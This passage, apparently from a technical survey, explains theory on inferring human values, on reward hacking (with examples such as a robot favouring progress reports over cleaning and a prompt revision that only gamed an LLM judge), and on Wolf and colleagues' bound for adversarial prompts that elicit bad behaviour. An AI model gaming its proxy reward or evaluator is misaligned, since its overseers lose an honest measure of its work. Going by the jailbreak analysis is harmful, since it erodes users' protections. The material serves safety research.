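| Rational: takes whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-rational: takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake |

An assistant that orders Clara's lunch should order cake in the first case and salad in the second, and can order either in the third.

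*Theorem.* For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R)=\pi$.

*Proof.* Let $p$ return $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. But it shows that further observation doesn't narrow down the reward, as it could in the commuter's case, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what Clara would do in every situation. If she switches to salad when cake costs more than £10, the rational explanation is that she likes cake but not at that price. An anti-rational explanation fits just as well. It says that she dislikes cake, enjoys spending large sums of money, and always does what she likes least.

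An assistant that picks the wrong explanation can do a lot of damage. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the best total reward anyone could get and the total that the policy gets:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V^*_R-V^{\pi}_R.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function. That largest regret is the gap between the best and worst possible totals under some reward function $R$. Under $R$, the assistant's regret is the best total minus its own. Under $-R$, the best and worst policies swap, so its regret is its own total under $R$ minus the worst. The two regrets add up to the full gap, so one of them must be at least half of it.

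For a single lunch with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. Always ordering cake could lead to that regret, while tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1. These are worst-case bounds, so they don't imply that Clara is likely to secretly hate cake.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor doesn't rule out the anti-rational Clara, even though she looks like a far-fetched explanation. They measure complexity by *Kolmogorov complexity* $K_L(x)$, the length of the shortest program in the programming language $L$ that prints a description of $x$. The argument has four steps.

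1. A program that prints a compatible pair becomes a program that prints the policy if it also applies the planner to the reward. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. In the other direction, a program that prints the policy easily becomes one that prints a *degenerate* pair. One such pair combines a planner that always returns $\pi$ with a reward of 0 for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever $\pi$ does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. A third reverses the signs of both parts of the second.
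3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest compatible pair, so Occam's razor has no strong reason to reject them in favour of the true one.
4. Any pair has a mirror image. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$. The mirror image of the true pair costs about two extra minus signs, and it reverses everything Clara values.

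The steps assume a language in which these small operations are short to write. Somebody could design a language in which "0" stands for the true pair and everything else takes a million characters, but that language would already contain the answer.

Explanations whose complexity is "within a small constant" of each other can also differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a mirror image that took ten more bits would be about a thousand times less probable than the true pair. But "take the lowest" takes no more bits to write than "take the highest", so the true pair isn't guaranteed to be the more probable one.

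Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. They first argue that a realistic planner has to specify the exact size of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true pair would have to get that difference right. They also argue that deciding what counts as a bias takes information that isn't in the policy, since Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently and people change their minds about which choices are rational. Finally, they note that thousands of years of thinking about rationality have not produced a simple recipe for it.

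That last argument is weak, because a short program can be very hard to find. But step 4 doesn't depend on the conjecture, and mistaking what someone wants for what they want to avoid is about as bad as an error can be.

Changing the measure of complexity doesn't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a degenerate pair stays near the minimum if the measure also counts running time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a hybrid that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

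### What counts as a normative assumption

The theorem applies to an observer who relies only on observed behaviour and a preference for simplicity. As a remedy, Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding a *normative assumption*, an assumption about the planner or the reward that cannot be deduced from observation. They compare this with David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

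Such an assumption can be very modest. Assuming that Clara usually takes what she likes better is enough to exclude the anti-rational and indifferent planners in the table. RLHF makes a similar assumption by using the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the higher score to the reply that wins more comparisons. The same comparisons would also fit judges who reliably pick the worse reply, if every score were reversed. Such judges are implausible, so the theorem is no reason to expect RLHF to get people's values backwards.

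Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with. If judges tend to choose confident replies even when those replies are wrong, the formula treats confidence as something the judges value. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly assuming people are rational can lead to worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour and keeping one's initial guess. It also finds that irrational behaviour can be especially informative to an observer who models it correctly. For example, judges' inconsistent choices help to reveal how much they care.

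The assumption can also be a numerical limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) let the observer declare this limit for each person, then keep every reward function that respects all the limits. Suppose the rewards for cake and salad cannot be negative and add up to 1. If Clara always takes cake and loses at most 0.2 by it, cake must be worth at least 0.4. If Dan has the same tastes but always takes salad, and loses at most 0.3, cake is worth at most 0.65. Kim and colleagues prove that, given suitable people to observe, this method can recover rewards under which the ideal behaviour is optimal, even if none of those people is close to optimal. But the declared limits have to be true, and behaviour can't establish that. The range from 0.4 to 0.65 also includes 0.5,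 at which cake and salad are worth the same and the choice doesn't matter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints allow rewards that make every choice equally good, and they need further devices to avoid them.

An assumption about the reward can reduce the ambiguity in behaviour, just as one about the planner can. Rawat and Rust describe economists who inferred what professional tennis players believe about the best direction to serve. The economists fixed the reward by assuming that the players wanted to win the game, which left only the beliefs to infer.

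Asking Clara what she likes does not settle what she values, because the formal model treats her answer as one more action. An anti-rational Clara who also says the opposite of what she means would give the same answer. Believing her is therefore a normative assumption, which is sensible but not always safe. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

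Brain data could provide information about how Clara decides that her policy does not contain, so the theorem does not cover it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, have guessed from his confidence that he holds four tens, and want to flatter him by losing. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, an inspector could check whether it assessed its cards or its opponent. But neurons have no labels, and even in a program the inspector would have to assume that a variable called "probability of winning" means what its name suggests.

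**Human text.** A language model is trained on an enormous number of remarks about what people want and where they go wrong. Writing is behaviour too, so these remarks don't prove that the writers understood each other correctly. But a model that predicts them well can presumably reproduce the assumptions behind them, such as that people who order cake tend to like it. Developers who rely on the model's judgement adopt those assumptions, even if they never write them down. How well this works for less obvious values is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address.

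The same theorem applies when people interpret each other's behaviour, yet they often agree about what somebody wants or that somebody has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. The theorem doesn't establish where these assumptions come from. People may draw them from their own case, as Clara would if she knew that she takes cake because she likes it and supposed that other people work in a similar way. The differences between American and Indian explanations suggest that people share these assumptions only in part, so a system built on one group's assumptions may misread another group.

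The choice of assumption also affects what a system may do to people. A program that assumes people are rational could show someone manipulative adverts and then infer from the purchase that they really wanted the product. But the purchase would also fit the explanation that the adverts overrode the buyer's preferences. Assuming that people are irrational brings a different danger, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

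### People who are still learning

Someone who has just joined a film streaming service may watch a bit of everything before settling on thrillers, so their early choices are a poor guide to their tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from behaviour that improves over time. A *learner* repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. A *predictor* sees the choices but not the rewards, and estimates the reward function at every step.

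The first assumption is that the learner has *no regret*, which here means that its average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. For example, if the total loss after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)=\sqrt{T}$, after 10,000 choices it is at most 100, or 0.01 per choice.

The predictor can then find the best action by assuming that the learner's previous choice was best. If it acts on this guess, it incurs the learner's losses one step later. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first guess loses at most 1, so the total loss is at most $1+f(T)$. If there are several situations, the predictor copies the learner's last choice in the same situation, and the 1 in this bound becomes the number of situations.

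Recovering the full reward function is impossible in general. Suppose the learner takes cake every day. This is optimal if cake and salad are both worth ½, and also if cake is worth 1 and salad 0. The two reward functions are about 0.71 apart, in straight-line distance between the points (½, ½) and (1, 0). Whatever the predictor guesses, it is at least 0.35 away from one of them, so over 1,000 days its total error can reach at least 350. This happens even though the learner is perfectly rational and has nothing left to learn. Because the learner never takes salad, its choices don't show how much worse salad would be, which matters if the cake runs out.

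The predictor is more likely to infer the rewards correctly if the learner sometimes takes the worse option. A *Boltzmann-rational* learner chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\hat R(a)}$, where $\hat R$ is its current estimate of the rewards and a larger $\beta$ makes its choices more consistent. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with its scores multiplied by $\beta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner's estimate gets closer to the true rewards over time. The predictor counts how often the learner has chosen each action and calculates which rewards would produce those frequencies. Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the predictor's average error shrinks towards zero.

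| What the predictor tries to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann-rational learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational chooser would take each action | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Guaranteed |

"Impossible" means that for every prediction method, there is some learner on which its average error doesn't shrink to zero. The upper conjecture is partly settled, at least when there is only one situation. Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at most twice the largest error in the estimates, so the guarantee at the bottom of the column already implies one for the best action. The conjecture is a neater bound on how fast the loss shrinks.

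The guarantee for Boltzmann-rational learners holds only after the learner has tried every action, and it is weaker when some actions are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that the model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of how good each action is.

The predictor also has to know $\beta$. If Clara takes cake 88 times in 100 and $\beta$ is 2, cake is worth $\frac12\ln(88/12)\approx 1$ more to her than salad. If $\beta$ is 1, the difference is about 2. If $\beta$ were −2, salad would be worth about 1 more to her than cake. The model allows only $\beta \geq 0$, so it excludes the anti-rational Clara by assumption.

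## Why imperfect reward functions can be exploited

A reward function inferred from behaviour, written by hand or fitted to human comparisons is at best an approximation of the true reward. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system does well by such a proxy but badly by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the track. They prove that hardly any proxies rule out reward hacking completely.

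### Proxies that never mislead

The *expected return* $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it earns on average, usually with a discount on later rewards. A proxy and a true reward function are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

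If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true return. This holds in two uninteresting cases, when the proxy is *trivial* and gives every policy the same return, or when it is *equivalent* and ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, provided that the robot can't partly clean a room. An outcome that scores higher on this proxy has at least one more of the rewarded rooms clean, and a clean kitchen can make up for only one room, so the higher-scoring outcome is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together.

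The first proxy can also be exploited if the robot is allowed to act randomly. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. This earns 0.5 on average under both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

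### Why the two rewards must point the same way

A policy's *visit counts* $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ record how often, on average, it takes each action $a$ in each situation $s$, again with a discount on later occasions. Its return is a weighted sum of them:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

A reward function is thus a vector of weights, and the effect of changing the policy depends only on those weights and the change in visit counts.

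*Theorem.* If a set of policies Π contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on Π are equivalent on Π.

A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Examples include the set of all policies, the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. The theorem therefore still applies when bad or very random policies are left out.

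The proof uses the fact that visit counts near such a policy can also shift slightly in every direction the environment permits. The shifts that leave the true return unchanged form a plane (or its equivalent in more dimensions), and those that leave the proxy return unchanged form another. If the planes differ, they cross, and some shifts between them raise the proxy return while lowering the true one. The two rewards in an unhackable pair must therefore have the same plane. Their returns must also rise on the same side of it, because otherwise every gain in proxy return would be a loss in true return. The two rewards therefore rank nearby policies the same way, and because returns are linear in visit counts, they rank all other policies the same way too.

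Suppose the robot's owner values each cleaned room at 1 and each progress report at 0, so the true weights are (1, 0). The proxy has weights (1, 0.1) because the developer thought that reports deserved a little credit. Now let the robot clean 0.05 fewer rooms per shift on average and send one more report, a move of (−0.05, +1):

$$\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}=1\times(-0.05)+0.1\times 1=0.05,\qquad \Delta J_{\text{true}}=-0.05.$$

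Cutting the credit for a report to 0.001 still leaves the pair hackable, because a move of (−0.0005, +1) has the same effect on a smaller scale.

### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues also give a positive theorem, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. In the corrected form, for any true reward function and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one straight line, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

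We can find one by gradually changing the true weights into their negatives, along a path that avoids trivial reward functions. Every strict ranking of two policies reverses along the way, and the two policies must tie before their order switches. At the first tie, the weights no longer give the original ranking, but they haven't reversed the order of any pair of policies.

The 2022 version required only that two policies in the set have different visit counts. If the set contains just two policies, a proxy must be equivalent (it ranks them correctly), hackable (it reverses them) or trivial (it scores them equally). The same is true of any number of policies whose visit counts lie on a line, because a single sign determines the whole ranking.

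The positive theorem is of little practical help, even though a neural network stored with finite precision can represent only finitely many policies. It guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and the method for finding it starts from the true reward, which the developer doesn't have. The geometric argument also still applies in practice. If the direction in parameter space that raises the proxy return fastest differs from the one that raises the true return fastest, some small change to the parameters raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

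### The same problem in world models

An agent with a perfect reward function can still go wrong if it plans with a faulty *world model*, which predicts how the environment responds to its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two world models as *exploitable* if one policy gets more reward than another under the first model but less under the second. Every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent world models is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set.

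The proof compares gradients rather than using the argument with planes, because the return is linear in rewards but not in the probabilities that make up a world model. If the two returns increase in different directions anywhere in the open set, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. If their gradients point the same way throughout the set, the two models must rank all policies identically, because each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities and agreement in a small region extends to the rest. The theorem about reward functions follows as a special case.

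The positive theorem for finite policy sets has no counterpart for world models. The paper gives an example of three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same order, so no two models can be both unexploitable and non-equivalent on that set.

A designer may not care about tiny reversals, so the paper also asks when two models can disagree by more than some amount $\varepsilon$ in both directions. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's predictions, measured by total variation distance. No such disagreement is possible if the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps for a discount factor $\gamma$, is at most

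$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 11 steps. A model that is a hundred times as accurate extends it only to 101.

### From a harmful change to a harmful system

These theorems guarantee that some change of policy raises the proxy return and does harm, but not that training will find it or that the harm will be large, so they don't show that alignment is impossible. Skalse and colleagues grant that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", but still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized", which goes further than the theorem. Their definition also counts policies that training would rarely find. A robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would score badly on a dishwashing proxy and very well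 on the true reward, and the possibility of such a policy is enough to make the proxy and true reward a hackable pair. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that hackability doesn't determine whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful.

The robot that sends reports shows that the harm from maximizing a proxy can depend on the environment. Suppose the robot works for 200 minutes and needs 20 minutes to clean a room. If a report takes five minutes, the robot can earn 10 by the proxy from ten rooms or 4 from forty reports. The best policy by the proxy is to clean all the time, which is what the owner wants. The harmful change is still possible, since a robot that is idle part of the time could give up one minute of cleaning and four idle minutes to send one more report. If a report takes only one minute and the reward functions stay the same, 200 reports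 earn 20 by the proxy, so the best policy is to send reports all the time and clean nothing.

A small error in the proxy can therefore cause a total loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a similar result for proxies that give a little credit to an intermediate step. In its main example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward but then forces the agent to wait a very long time, so an agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays at the intermediate step forever.

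The method of optimisation also matters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes the behaviour a method can represent from the behaviour it is likely to discover. Suppose one in 100,000 of a chatbot's replies fools the reward model. A developer who generates 16 replies to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one will encounter such a reply on about 16 prompts in 100,000. Training that repeatedly reinforces high scores can make such replies common.

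Pan and colleagues (2022) built flawed proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Gao and colleagues (2023) trained language models against a reward model and found that its score kept rising while an independent measure of quality declined. This decline isn't inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout as optimisation gets stronger or changes direction once.

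Wahi describes a more recent case from his own earlier work, in which an automatic revision of a prompt raised a language-model judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had only adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This is one example, and it shows no measured loss, but it fits the pattern described in a 2026 survey. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* finds that total collapse is rare in large models, and that more often a model learns to look good under evaluation without doing what the developers wanted.

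### When leaving something out guarantees a loss

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which harm is certain. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot's proxy covers fewer than $L$ of them. Resources are limited, so once they run out, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. The robot keeps increasing the proxy until the proxy is as close as possible to its maximum.

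If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further to increase one in the proxy.

Their example is a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a utility of 16, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Optimising the proxy first raises utility to 20, with all four attributes at 5. If none of them can fall below zero, it then lowers utility to about 14.1, with the first two near 7.1 and the others at zero. Someone who checked only the early results would have good reason to trust the proxy.

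The loss in this example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns unlimited loss. For any level of utility, however low, completely optimising any incomplete proxy leaves utility at or below that level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every level $u$, the achievable states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set, so no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays above $u$.

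That condition fails when, for example, utility is $x+y$ and resources limit $x+y$ to 10, because the robot can move a thousand units from $y$ to $x$ without changing utility. The condition holds if each further unit of $x$ adds less utility than the last and each further unit taken from $y$ removes more. The theorem also requires an omitted attribute whose minimum value is very low and a robot that never stops optimising. The NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was favourable, but one concern was how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

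*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a more recent theorem by Wang and Huang, in which an agent under-invests in any quality its evaluation omits. This is a much weaker conclusion than unlimited loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The reward function can refer to the whole state of the world, for instance to discourage side effects, or the person can keep revising the proxy as results come in.

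### Staying close to a policy that works

A developer usually has a tolerable policy before optimisation starts, such as a chatbot that imitates good replies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to this *base policy*. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

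In one traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true aim is short journeys. When people drive normally, higher average speeds mean shorter journeys. But a fleet of autonomous cars optimised for average speed blocks the slip road onto the motorway, so the traffic already on the motorway moves fast while the cars trying to join it wait indefinitely.

The correlation breaks down because the new policy reaches situations that the base policy almost never produced. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this shift by the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies' visit counts, after scaling each set of counts to add up to 1:

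$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{0}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{0}(s,a)},$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are the scaled counts of the new policy and the base policy. They prove that, if the new policy does nothing that the base policy would never do,

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Each gain is the change in average reward relative to the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and $\chi^2$ is 0.25, so the square-root term is 0.3. A proxy gain of 0.4 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125, while a proxy gain of 0.2 guarantees only that any true loss is no more than 0.125.

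This doesn't contradict the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, because harmful changes still exist, but a policy with a positive bound is better than the starting point. However, the developer has to know $r$, and estimating it takes some independent evidence about the true reward. There is also no guarantee that any policy will achieve a positive bound.

The usual KL penalty in RLHF is less sensitive to rare behaviour than a chi-squared penalty. When the dangerous reply in the earlier example becomes 100 times as likely, the KL divergence is less than 0.004, but the chi-squared divergence is about 0.1. In tasks with many steps, the KL penalty also compares only the choice of action in each situation. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin every time stays close to the base policy by that measure, even as the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range.

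Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs for three of these environments, and higher numbers are better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
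| Proxy with chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Optimising the proxy alone did serious damage in all three, and a penalty prevented most or all of it. The chatbot's advantage from the chi-squared penalty is small. Its "true" reward was also only a larger reward model, and the researchers found that enough optimisation could hack that model too. The table shows each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer couldn't observe. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this approach by training against every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, instead of one.

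A penalty for moving away from the base policy is less useful when that policy is poor, because staying close to it rules out large improvements. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes correcting the proxy reward instead. The method trains a policy on the proxy, collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and learns a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. It then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

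They prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The repaired reward and the true reward are then unhackable, but only relative to the set of those two policies. The proof assumes that the comparisons contain no errors, that they cover every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce, and that people judge each trajectory by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones.

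The experiments used noisy simulated preferences in four environments, including the traffic and glucose tasks. With the number of comparisons available, the method matched or beat every alternative, even when the reference policy was random. Longer training on the repaired rewards did not worsen results in the traffic task or a pandemic simulation, but in the glucose task it eventually made the patient's results worse again.

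## The claim that prompts can elicit any behaviour a language model has

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) claim in the abstract of *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, within the limits of their framework, any behaviour a model has a nonzero probability of showing can be triggered by some prompt. They add that longer prompts can trigger it with higher probability. They conclude that training which makes unwanted behaviour rarer without eliminating it leaves a model open to adversarial prompts, which are written to make it misbehave.

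### A model as a mixture of two authors

Wolf and colleagues call their framework *Behavior Expectation Bounds*. A behaviour is a quality such as politeness or honesty, and a function $B$ gives every sentence a score for it, from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). A model's score after a prompt $s$ is the average score of the next sentence it writes:

$$B_P(s)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(\cdot\mid s)}[B(x)].$$

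If a shop's chatbot answers a question politely 95% of the time (score 1) and rudely 5% of the time (score −1), its average score after that question is 0.9.

The framework then splits the model's probability distribution over texts into an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

The chatbot behaves as if it tossed a heavily weighted coin before writing anything. With probability $\alpha$ a rude author writes the whole text, and otherwise a polite author does. Wolf and colleagues motivate this by pointing out that the training data come from many sources, which differ in politeness. Sorting the sources into a rude group and a polite group gives the two components.

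The main theorem makes two assumptions about them:

- *The ill-behaved component stays bad.* Its score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt.
- *The components stay distinguishable.* However many sentences $P_-$ has already written, the KL divergence of its next sentence from that of $P_+$ is on average more than $\beta$.

With natural logarithms, a $\beta$ of 10 means that the rude author is at least $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely as the polite one to write a sentence typical of the rude author.

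*Theorem.* Under these assumptions, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a prompt after which the model's score is below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. A prompt of this many sentences is long enough:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

### How a prompt changes the weights

The weight $\alpha$ applies only before the model has read anything. A prompt is evidence about which author is at work, and Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

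$$\frac{w_-(s)}{w_+(s)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)},$$

where $w_-(s)$ and $w_+(s)$ are the weights of the two components after the prompt $s$. A text that would be ordinary for the rude author and extraordinary for the polite one therefore moves the weight towards the rude author.

For $k$ sentences sampled from $P_-$, the logarithm of the last ratio averages more than $\beta k$. At least one text must reach the average, so some prompt of $k$ sentences multiplies the odds by at least $e^{\beta k}$. The table shows the weight of the ill-behaved component when $\beta$ is 10 and each sentence multiplies the odds by exactly $e^{10}$.

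| Sentences in the prompt | Starting from $\alpha=10^{-9}$ | Starting from $\alpha=10^{-18}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-18}$ |
| 1 | 0.00002 | $2\times10^{-14}$ |
| 2 | 0.33 | $5\times10^{-10}$ |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | Over 0.9999 | 0.19 |
| 5 | Over 0.9999 | 0.9998 |

Once the well-behaved component has almost no weight, the model behaves like $P_-$. Any two scores differ by at most 2, so the model's score is within $2w_+(s)$ of the score of $P_-$, which is at most $\gamma$.

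For $\alpha=10^{-9}$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the three logarithms in the length formula are 20.7, 2.3 and 1.4, which add up to 24.4. With $\beta=10$, the formula therefore gives a length of about 2.4 sentences, or three in practice. For $\alpha=10^{-18}$, it gives about 4.5. Making the ill-behaved component a billion times rarer adds only about two sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$.

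A second version of the theorem adds the assumption that the log ratio has a variance of less than $\sigma^2$ per sentence. It shows that most sufficiently long texts generated by $P_-$ then have the same effect. If $\beta$ is 20 and $\sigma^2$ is 50, five sentences or slightly more are enough at least 90% of the time.

The components don't have to remain equally easy to tell apart. Suppose the first sentence contributes 10 to the log ratio, the second $10/\sqrt2$, the third $10/\sqrt3$ and so on. The sum passes 24.4 at the fourth sentence, and with enough sentences it passes any number. But if each contribution is half the previous one, the sum never exceeds 20, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these values of $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$.

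All these lengths are upper limits on what an attacker needs, so a shorter prompt might also work. The theorem therefore doesn't support Wolf and colleagues' suggestion that limiting prompt length might protect a better aligned model because such a model requires a longer prompt. If the rude author occasionally uses a word that the polite author never uses, a single sentence containing that word identifies the rude author, however small $\alpha$ is.

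### System prompts, conversations and repeated sampling

Developers usually put a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, before anything the user types. Bayes' rule then works in the developer's favour, because text typical of the polite author raises the weight of $P_+$. Wolf and colleagues prove that an ill-behaved component can still take over if the user's text is long enough. A system prompt of $m$ sentences written by $P_+$ adds this to the guaranteed length:

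$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}m+\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{m}{\delta}}+1.$$

Here $\beta'$ is an upper limit on the average evidence for $P_+$ that a sentence by $P_+$ provides, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The theorem as printed also has $\delta$ in one place where its proof has $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha=10^{-9}$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ as before, and $\beta=20$, $\beta'=30$, $\sigma^2=50$ and $\delta=0.1$, a system prompt of 20 sentences raises the guaranteed length from about 1.2 sentences to about 37.

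A chatbot's polite refusals have a similar effect in conversation, because each one becomes part of the text the chatbot reads next and makes another polite reply more likely. With the same figures, and five replies of four sentences each, the guaranteed total rises to about 61 sentences across all the user's messages. This result and the one about system prompts also assume that the components stay distinguishable after any text that ends in a bad sentence, and that $P_-$ is always more likely than $P_+$ to write any given bad sentence.

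The developer could also generate $n$ replies and show the user only the one with the highest behaviour score. According to Wolf and colleagues, this adds $(\log n)/\beta$ to the length. With $\beta=10$, choosing the best of 10,000 replies would add less than one sentence.

Their proof of this has a gap. When all $n$ replies come from $P_-$, it treats the best of them as an ordinary reply from $P_-$. Suppose the ill-behaved component writes a bad sentence (−1) three quarters of the time and a good one (1) the rest of the time, whatever the prompt. Its average score is −0.5, so it satisfies the assumption with $\gamma=-0.5$. But 16 replies from it are all bad only about 1% of the time, so the best of the 16 has an average score of about 0.98, and no prompt can bring the system near −0.5. The argument works for a component that never writes anything good.

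### The experiments on Llama 2

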